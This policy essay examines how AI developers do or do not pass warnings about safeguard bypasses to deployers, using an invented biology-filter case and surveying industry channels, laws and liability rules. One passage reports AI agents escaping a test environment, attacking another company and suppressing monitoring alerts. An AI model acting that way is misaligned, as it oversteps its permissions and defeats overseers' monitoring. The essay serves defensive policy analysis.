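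In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged information about weaknesses, along with collections of bypasses and improved safety procedures. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* described a plan to admit outsiders on a trial basis, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May the Forum was still working on that expansion and exploring exchanges with governments. It also planned to distribute more safety tools and resources beyond its members. Those might eventually reach deployers, but the Forum announced no plan to admit deployers to the exchange.

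The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it has not said how many items were shared or how many weaknesses were repaired. It is also unclear whether members may use what they learn to warn customers. The agreement limits members to nine uses of this information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting misuse. Notifying customers is not on the list, though a member could argue that a notice is part of a safeguard.

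Larkbench can still benefit, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host models. If OpenAI told Amazon about a new kind of bypass, Amazon could strengthen the filters around a model that Larkbench rents from it, which would protect Larkbench without sharing the warning with it.

The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that people share more information, and more useful information, when the group and subject are well defined. That is a good argument for keeping bypasses among six companies. But the Forum also warns that information can miss those who most need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it, and this clearly applies to deployers. Its comparison of channels lists "affected parties" under incident response, not under information sharing. A deployer might therefore first hear from a developer during an emergency.

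**Sector centres.** Organisations in one field, such as water, finance or healthcare, exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Members generally don't need security clearances. A hospital or bank that deploys a model can join the centre for its sector, and Larkbench could probably join BIO-ISAC, a non-profit centre for biotechnology that started in 2021. Staff at such a centre would know that it is odd for a yeast laboratory to ask about bacteria, which a general security agency might not.

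These centres mainly warn members about attacks on the members themselves, so a developer would have to start sending them misuse warnings. They also need money, and the American centre for state and local governments began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in 2025. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and losing a cheap source of warnings would hurt these members most.

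The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo was still going through the government and that there was no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. The government does not appear to have launched the centre since. Even if it does, a company that sells software to yeast laboratories may not count as critical infrastructure.

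In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chip company NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the draft closest to what Larkbench needs. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE. The draft also calls for timely notice to affected organisations and for independent governance that no single vendor controls. SAFE could publish detection rules and ready-made tests that a deployer could use without knowing about the original incident.

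NVIDIA presented SAFE mainly as a response to failures of AI agents, so SAFE might not accept a report about false laboratories. The alliance published its rules as a draft for comment and had not yet settled who would count as an affected organisation. If the rules cover only the victims of an attack, Larkbench will not be told when someone misuses a model through its product.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

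The United States has already tried a free warning service that needs no clearance. CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to exchange unclassified signs of hacking, such as the internet addresses attackers use, in a form computers can read. A company joins by signing terms of use. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined the service's record in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

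| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The volume of shared material collapsed in 2022, mainly because a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing. It later recovered, mostly because of one cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of the material in the public collection and 83 percent in the federal one.

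The inspector general blamed poor outreach for the loss of participants. The Record reported the same criticism in 2024, when CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supply data. An earlier audit by DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the overall quality of the information. The ten participants who gave feedback for the 2025 report found the service useful, but the auditors had approached 135, and those who dislike the service may be less likely to respond.

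Only 87 participants in the service in 2024 were outside the federal government. In the same year, CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector. The first figure counts organisations, not people, and some of them are sharing centres that pass the data on to their own members, so the service reaches more people than that figure suggests. Still, removing the need for a clearance did not by itself bring companies in.

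The service cost about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plan to close it. The 2015 law behind the service also protects companies that share such information from some lawsuits. The law now runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

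Judging by this record, the number of messages is a poor measure of a misuse-warning channel's success, because one contributor can increase it tenfold while almost nobody joins. A twelve-person company has nobody to connect a feed of millions of indicators to its systems. Larkbench needs perhaps one message a year, in ordinary English, with a telephone number.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. A clearinghouse collects warnings from many sources, checks them and sends them to those who can act. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to cope with the large number of software flaws that AI models were finding. It also removes duplicate reports, decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates repairs. Participation is voluntary, and it cannot order a company to fix anything.

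Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* names the Treasury as its manager, while a legal analysis on Mondaq lists the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (under its new name, the Department of War). At the launch, the administration had not specified who would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protection matters because a store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for attackers.

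CISA sends the findings through VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's existing platform for coordinated disclosure. If Gold Eagle learned of a flaw in Larkbench's own software, Larkbench, as the maker, could hear about it before publication. If the flaw were in a component that Larkbench uses, Larkbench would probably have to wait for the component's maker to release a fix. Neither case involves someone misusing Model M to learn about pathogens.

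Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told CyberScoop that phishing with AI tools may turn out to be ordinary phishing, for which existing channels could work, or something different that needs new ones.

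The practical difficulty is the number of cases. In late October, Jay Gazlay of CISA said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of them, with an AI system to sort them as they arrive. Spending half an hour on each of 200,000 cases would occupy about 55 people for a year. Gazlay also said that most flaws can safely go unrepaired and that, before telling anybody to act, "I need to see proof" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*).

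Requiring proof that a bypass works would be dangerous in a clearinghouse for biological misuse, though it is sensible for software flaws. The most convincing proof is the bypass itself with the model's answers, which is what a developer should share least. The clearinghouse would collect the most hazardous material from every developer in one place. It could avoid this by accepting a signed statement from a tester who had seen the proof, and asking for the method only when two testers disagreed.

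### Two academic designs

In 2024, researchers proposed two broader systems to give governments earlier knowledge of what advanced models can do. Deployers have only a small role in either.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the process for reporting software flaws to dangerous AI abilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Any developer or outside researcher who found evidence of such an ability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory. The coordinator would pass the important ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies organised into working groups by subject. The defenders would get as much time as possible to respond before the public learned of the ability.

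O'Brien and colleagues list what different recipients could do with a report. Governments could protect weak points in society, AI companies could reduce the immediate danger, and companies that supply computing power could add security and keep records. Other private companies, which would include Larkbench, could take steps that depend on the risk. But Larkbench couldn't tell from a report that "Model M can now help design pathogens" which customers to check. The coordinator, or a working group on biology, would have to add the signs of misuse and find the deployers.

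The proposal could still help deployers if the coordinator also took on the job of warning them. Because it would see reports from several developers, it could notice that the same ability had appeared in three models and write one notice for the deployers of all three. O'Brien and colleagues describe their structure as a minimum that leaves room for other routes. They also worry that vague definitions would lead companies to report too much, as has happened with reports of child sexual abuse material. An overloaded coordinator is unlikely to get round to warning Larkbench.

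*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report three kinds of information. Details of how they build and use their models would go only to governments. Information on risks and harms, and on measures against them, would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer could hide its name from everyone except the government to protect its reputation.

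A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to take part and stop competitors from benefiting without contributing. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually for participating in good faith. They leave open when information should be shared, including whether governments should receive it before other developers do.

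Deployers are not among the recipients, so this system would send Larkbench nothing directly, though Larkbench could use some of the information. The biology example from Kolt and colleagues includes procedures for alerting others to threats and records of people breaking a model's usage rules. A participating developer could rewrite these for its own deployers, but the proposal doesn't require this.

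The rule about contributing would need to change if deployers joined. Among developers, it prevents a competitor from gaining an unfair advantage. But a deployer that acts on a warning without contributing still serves the warning's purpose, which is to protect the public. Small deployers would also have little to contribute until somebody misused their product, so a strict rule would exclude them until it was too late. It would be fairer to require a working contact address and a short reply to each notice saying what the deployer checked and found, even if it found nothing. The developer would then learn how far the misuse had spread, which it can't see from its own records.

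## What developers must tell deployers and what they may withhold

The channels now in use are voluntary. Some laws require developers to disclose safety information, but they mainly address a model's release and are much less clear about weaknesses discovered months later.

### European documentation for companies that build on a model

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system in their work, such as the yeast laboratory that uses Larkbench's software. Larkbench would be a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into its own system.

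Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act benefits only downstream providers, meaning companies that intend to build on a general-purpose model. The model's developer must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement has applied to newly released models since August 2025, including models that foreign developers offer in Europe.

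Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and how the developer distributes the model;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the software and tools that a company needs to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer selected them.

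The list does not include known weaknesses or methods of misuse. For the most powerful models, the developer must also record its test results and describe its attempts to break the safeguards, but that record is for regulators, and Larkbench has no right to see it.

Article 53 probably requires a developer to correct documentation that a new finding has made false or seriously incomplete, but not to send anyone a prompt warning. The warning about Model M arguably belongs in that documentation, because Annex XII is only a minimum, the documentation must stay up to date, and a biology safeguard that users can bypass is a limitation worth understanding. But the safeguard may be a separate filter and not part of the model, which would weaken this argument. The developer also only has to make the documentation available, so it could correct a web page that Larkbench never visits.

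The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds a right for downstream providers to request information from developers who sign it. Developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests and, except in unusual circumstances, answer within 14 days. Downstream providers can request further information that they need to understand the model or comply with the Act.

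Larkbench could therefore ask whether the developer knows of any way around the biology safeguard that affects its product, but it would have to ask without any sign that something was wrong. If it asked on 28 April, the day the tester reported the weakness, the developer could answer as late as 12 May, two days before the repair.

The Code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, and its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a few attempts to misuse Model M would not count. The chapter's list of possible safeguards also includes tools that help others reduce the risk, and a filter for Larkbench could be one of these. The chapter contains no general commitment to warn downstream companies about new misuse.

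Article 53(1)(b) preserves protection for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it does not mention hazardous information. The developer can still keep the tester's log private because Annex XII does not require it. But a developer that wanted an explicit legal ground for withholding a dangerous detail would have to call it a trade secret.

Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that run downloadable models most need advice because they install their own safeguards, but the exemption may leave them with the weakest claim to documentation.

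### What California and New York make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of these risks, describes outside evaluators' role and gives people a way to contact the developer.

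Deployers get only these public documents. A developer must publish a new report if it substantially modifies a model, but retraining a separate filter may not count as a substantial modification.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain injuries, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the attempts on Model M probably wouldn't count. Even if they did, Larkbench couldn't read the report, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

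SB 53 may still push some developers to speak, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that had published "our safeguard prevents help with pathogens" would take a legal risk by leaving that sentence online after confirming the bypass. But it could remove the risk by deleting the sentence, without telling deployers why.

The law allows a developer to redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

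New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's law closely, so large developers will publish similar documents and can redact them on broadly the same grounds. As in California, deployers will get the same information as the public. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

### The draft federal guidance

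NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, comes closest among American documents to requiring advice for deployers, but it has no legal force. It recommends that developers publish regular reports that include the steps deployers should take against misuse. It also recommends that developers describe their safeguards in as much detail as they can without making those safeguards ineffective.

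The draft also recommends giving deployers and others in the supply chain more detailed information "as appropriate", including threat profiles, which explain who might misuse a model, for what task, and how harm would follow. A note excludes classified or highly sensitive information that is not widely known. Under the same note, developers should weigh the risks of sharing against the benefits when deciding whom to tell and in how much detail. Developers should also keep a summary of who receives what kind of information, which would show that nobody had written to Larkbench.

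NIST recommends sharing verified reports of actual misuse with relevant third parties, and gives incident databases and other developers as examples. Deployers could qualify as relevant third parties, but a developer following the examples might not think of them.

NIST released the draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Days after the release, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. Developers can still adopt the recommendations, but deployers can't require them to.

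| Rule | What a company like Larkbench gets | Does it cover a new misuse warning? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Technical documentation | Arguably, if the finding makes the documentation wrong |
| EU Code of Practice | Answers to necessary questions, normally within 14 days | Possibly, if Larkbench asks and the developer has signed |
| California's SB 53 | The public documents | No, apart from correcting a misleading statement |
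| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public documents | Not as a notice to deployers |
| Federal draft guidance | Published advice, and more detail "as appropriate" | In spirit, but it is voluntary and unfinished |

American courts might fill part of the gap. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many judges follow, recognises a duty to warn after a sale if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, and if the risk is great enough to justify the effort.

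Larkbench's case fits these conditions well if the developer or host has its address. But courts have not settled whether a rented AI model is a product, or how far a developer is liable for a user's crime. The second condition also discourages developers from keeping a list of their deployers, because a developer without one can say that it could not identify them.

### Legal protection for companies that share warnings

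A developer's lawyers may advise caution before it warns a deployer such as Larkbench. An innocent customer named in the notice could sue for defamation. A user could complain about a breach of privacy, and someone harmed later could use the notice as evidence that the developer knew about the weakness. If several developers agreed to refuse the same customer, competition authorities might suspect a boycott.

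For hacking, Congress dealt with many of these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the act's main protections. Companies can exchange cybersecurity information without liability under antitrust law or for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Information they share keeps any trade secret protection or legal privilege it had. Freedom of information laws, including state ones, do not apply to what companies share, so a public university could keep a qualifying warning private.

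Larkbench's warning probably doesn't qualify. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* explains that the law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its definitions concern attacks on computer systems and the data they hold. A notice that criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks could fit, but someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen threatens people while the computer system keeps working normally. A lawyer could argue that bypassing the filter defeats a security control, but the law defines those controls as ones that protect a system or its information.

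The protection is also temporary, since the law now expires on 11 December 2026. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and again briefly early in 2026. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. As of early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns in the law, as an obstacle to a long extension.

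Law firms and business groups say that fear of lawsuits matters a great deal when companies decide whether to share information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits CISA 2015 with letting companies share information without fear of ruinous lawsuits, and with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American telephone networks. According to Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would be fundamentally at risk without the law.

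A lack of legal protection may not be the main obstacle to sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the lapse in protection in October 2025 seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. This is weak evidence, because the lapse lasted about six weeks and companies could expect Congress to restore the protection, which it later did retroactively. Automated Indicator Sharing provides stronger evidence, because the service lost most of its participants after 2020 even though the law protected them throughout.

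A careful author can also avoid some of the feared risks. In 2014, before the law existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer writing to its own customers is not making an agreement with competitors. The invented notice about Model M names no customer, so it does not defame anyone or disclose anyone's data.

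Developers' fear that a disclosure will be used as evidence against them is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The suit cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

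But the attorney general also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying less might not have prevented the lawsuit. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been open about the incident and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

A law that protected accurate, good-faith misuse notices to deployers would remove a real excuse for silence. It would probably help Larkbench less than a rule that made a named person responsible for sending the notices.

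### Responsibility for a danger nobody disclosed

Suppose a user of Larkbench's software gets dangerous help from Model M in early May, and people are harmed. The developer knew of the weakness by then but had told no deployer. Larkbench could defend itself like this:

1. A company is responsible for a harm only if it could reasonably have prevented it.
2. It could reasonably have prevented a harm only if it knew of the danger or should have known.
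3. Larkbench did not know, and had no reasonable way of finding out.
4. Therefore Larkbench is not responsible.

Premise 1 holds for blame but not always for compensation. Many legal systems make the seller of a defective product pay even if the seller was careful, because the seller can buy insurance and the victim often can't. New European rules extend this liability to software sold from 9 December 2026. In many countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997, the EU's highest court held under the older rules that only accessible knowledge counts. A finding kept secret in the developer's files might therefore not count against Larkbench, though that argument is untested for AI.

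The second premise is easy to apply too broadly. Even without hearing of the bypass, Larkbench could foresee that somebody might pose as a scientist to use a biology product. If it opened accounts for anyone with an email address, it neglected an ordinary precaution that would have helped against many dangers, including this one. NIST likewise treats the developer's information as a starting point and expects deployers to manage the risks of their own product and customers.

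One objection to premise 3 is that if not knowing were a complete defence, a deployer would do best to name no safety contact, leave notices unread and never ask the developer anything. Courts usually deal with this by asking what a reasonable company would have known. A company of twelve people might be expected to read the model's documentation and give the host a working address, but it would not be expected to rediscover a bypass that took a specialist to find.

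So a narrower version of the argument holds. Larkbench is responsible for precautions it should have taken anyway, but not for failing to look for a sign that only the developer knew about.

If the developer kept quiet out of carelessness or embarrassment, it should clearly bear the rest of the loss. But it may have had a good reason, for example that a leaked notice would have done more harm than the misuse. A government may also have classified the finding and forbidden the developer to share it. Silence may then have been the right choice, but it was meant to protect the public at the risk of harm through companies that weren't warned, and it would be unfair to make those companies pay for it. Whoever decided on silence should cover the loss, which would also give them a reason to consider deployers' interests when they decide.

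In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers, hosts (which it calls inference providers), deployers and users to each secure the systems they control. This is a sensible starting point because it gives each duty to someone who can carry it out. For instance, Larkbench controls who gets an account, and the host controls the filters on its own computers.

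Control is not enough, however. Larkbench controlled its accounts throughout April but had no reason to check the new laboratories among them. A law on this model should therefore also require anyone who knows of a serious weakness to tell those whose controls could reduce the harm, unless telling them would make matters worse. The proposal covers only cybersecurity, so legislators would have to extend the principle to biology. They should also remember that a developer benefits when some of its duties move to its customers.

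### When a warning shifts the blame

The opposite danger is that a developer sends a warning mainly to protect itself. Suppose Larkbench receives this:

> Customers may attempt to misuse Model M for harmful biological purposes. Deployers are responsible for taking all appropriate precautions.

This notice doesn't enable Larkbench to do anything it couldn't do before, but after an attack the developer can produce it and say that Larkbench knew. American drug companies have a legitimate defence of this kind. If a company adequately warns the doctor about a prescription drug, it generally doesn't have to warn the patient too, and a patient who was not told may have a claim only against the doctor. This is reasonable because doctors have the training to use the warning and can prescribe something else. Larkbench's two biologists don't have comparable training, since they have never worked in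 biosecurity.

A developer that is protected by every notice it sends will also send too many. If it sent 40 vague notices a year and Larkbench spent three hours on each, Larkbench would spend 120 hours, or three working weeks, on them and could easily miss the one that mattered.

Larkbench can always switch off protocol drafting or stop using the model in response to a warning. It is fair to expect this when the warning is grave and specific, but not when it would be true of every model on the market, because a deployer that took such a warning seriously would have to close.

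A better rule would shift responsibility to the recipient only for the actions requested in a notice, and only if the recipient had the time and means to carry them out. In the earlier notice about Model M, Larkbench was asked to demand proof of an institution and review accounts opened since 1 April. If Larkbench ignored the notice, it should be responsible for an impostor those checks would have caught, but not for the bypass itself or for an attacker who used a different disguise.

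If deployers have no protection from liability, their lawyers may advise them not to receive notices at all. The 2015 sharing law guards against this for hacking by stating that it creates no duty to share information, to warn others, or to act on what a company receives. That removes the fear that joining a channel creates new liability, but it goes too far for misuse warnings. A company that learned of false laboratories in its own product and did nothing should not be able to rely on such a clause. Protecting deployers who respond in good faith would preserve the incentive to read notices and to act on them.

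### Calling embarrassing facts hazardous

A developer has good reason to withhold the method of a bypass. It may also want to withhold facts that would lose it money or damage its reputation, and it could cite public safety to hide that motive.

| Fact about Model M | Could an attacker use it? | Would it embarrass the developer or help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that get past the filter | Yes | Yes |
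| The developer waited a week before starting a repair | Hardly, once the repair is finished | Yes |
| The filter wrongly blocks 8 percent of ordinary biology questions | Hardly | Yes |
| The filter misses 30 percent of dangerous requests | Yes, it encourages further attempts | Yes |
| How the developer trained the filter cheaply | Perhaps, if it reveals gaps | Yes |

These invented figures illustrate why the problem is hard to police. A serious weakness is usually both hazardous and embarrassing, so an honest developer and a self-serving one may redact the same line and give the same reason. An outsider can't tell them apart without seeing the text. If the developer still withholds the line after the weakness has been repaired and can no longer be exploited anywhere, embarrassment becomes the more likely explanation.

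Trade secrecy is even easier to claim too broadly. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that under American law, almost any information can qualify if its owner keeps it secret and gains commercially from the secrecy. That can include knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, so a company can claim the label whenever it has an argument for it.

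Hattingh was criticising state bills, including California's, as they stood in September 2025. He pointed out that even an honest trade secret claim could defeat the purpose of a disclosure. If competitors could copy a new safety test from its basic idea alone, the developer could black out the whole test and still comply. The law California then enacted kept the trade secret exception, even for facts the public needs, and created no special procedure for challenging a redaction.

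The penalties may not deter abuse either. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. If a needless redaction counts as a violation and the state has a 10 percent chance of catching it, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A developer that would lose a $5 million contract by disclosing the redacted information still gains by hiding it. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to be $50 million to deter the developer, though the damage to its reputation if the story came out would make up some of that amount.

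California officials complain of similar behaviour. According to the state's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered subpoenas about its agents partly with "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". The state calls this obstruction. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and some of the redactions may have protected other companies that the agents attacked. If an attorney general with a subpoena can't tell which explanation is right, a small deployer probably can't either.

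### Checks on withholding

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged reason for each redaction | Redactions with no reason; a developer that gives the same reason for everything | A false reason in convincing words |
| Outside reviewer who sees the full text | Facts that are embarrassing but harmless | Anything the developer never wrote down or didn't show |
| Expiry date | Secrecy that outlasts its reason | Wrongful secrecy while the information is still useful |
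| Government power to challenge | Trade secret claims that fail the legal test | Cases that officials have no time to examine |

The easiest check is to have developers log their reasons for withholding information. California already requires a short explanation in the published document, and the review committees that Navaie proposed would go further by recording who could misuse the material and how. A log cannot prove that a reason is true, but it commits the developer to one. If the stated reason is that a weakness still works, the developer should release the information once it stops working.

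Of these checks, only an outside reviewer can separate dangerous facts from embarrassing ones before the information loses its value. The reviewer can do this without reading every redaction. Suppose a developer makes 200 redactions a year and 40 have no good justification. A reviewer who examines 10 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40. If only 10 of the 200 are unjustified, the chance falls to about 41 percent, so a small sample is more likely to reveal frequent abuse than occasional abuse.

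Each reviewer is also one more person who could leak the material, and only someone with a clearance can review a classified finding. Making reviewers independent is harder than giving them access. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that public reports are to follow. This shows a developer can open very sensitive material to outsiders. But OpenAI chose the four, and their announced work is to test models and safeguards, not to judge what OpenAI withholds from its customers.

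The expiry of redactions should depend on an event as well as a date, because the weakness may still be exploitable when the date arrives. For Model M, the developer could lift the redactions once every host has installed the new filter, and review them after six months if any host has not.

Hattingh proposes that developers submit their trade secret redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general. The attorney general could challenge the redactions, but would first have to hear from the company and consider other ways of disclosing the substance. Hattingh would also forbid trade secret redactions of facts that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. A developer could still withhold such facts by claiming that disclosing them would be dangerous.

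He argues that states should write this exception early. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation if the government published pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but not if it published data Monsanto had submitted when the law made no such promise. The longer the law always protects developers' secrets, the stronger their argument that they were entitled to rely on that protection.

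These checks apply only to documents that a developer has written. If the developer finds the bypass in April, repairs it in May and never drafts a notice, a reviewer has no redaction to question, and Larkbench never learns that it had accounts to check. The log should therefore include decisions not to warn. An entry could give the date of the finding, the number of deployers affected, the reason for telling none of them, and the date of the next review. The reviewer could then ask the developer for the two or three sentences it could safely have sent Larkbench.
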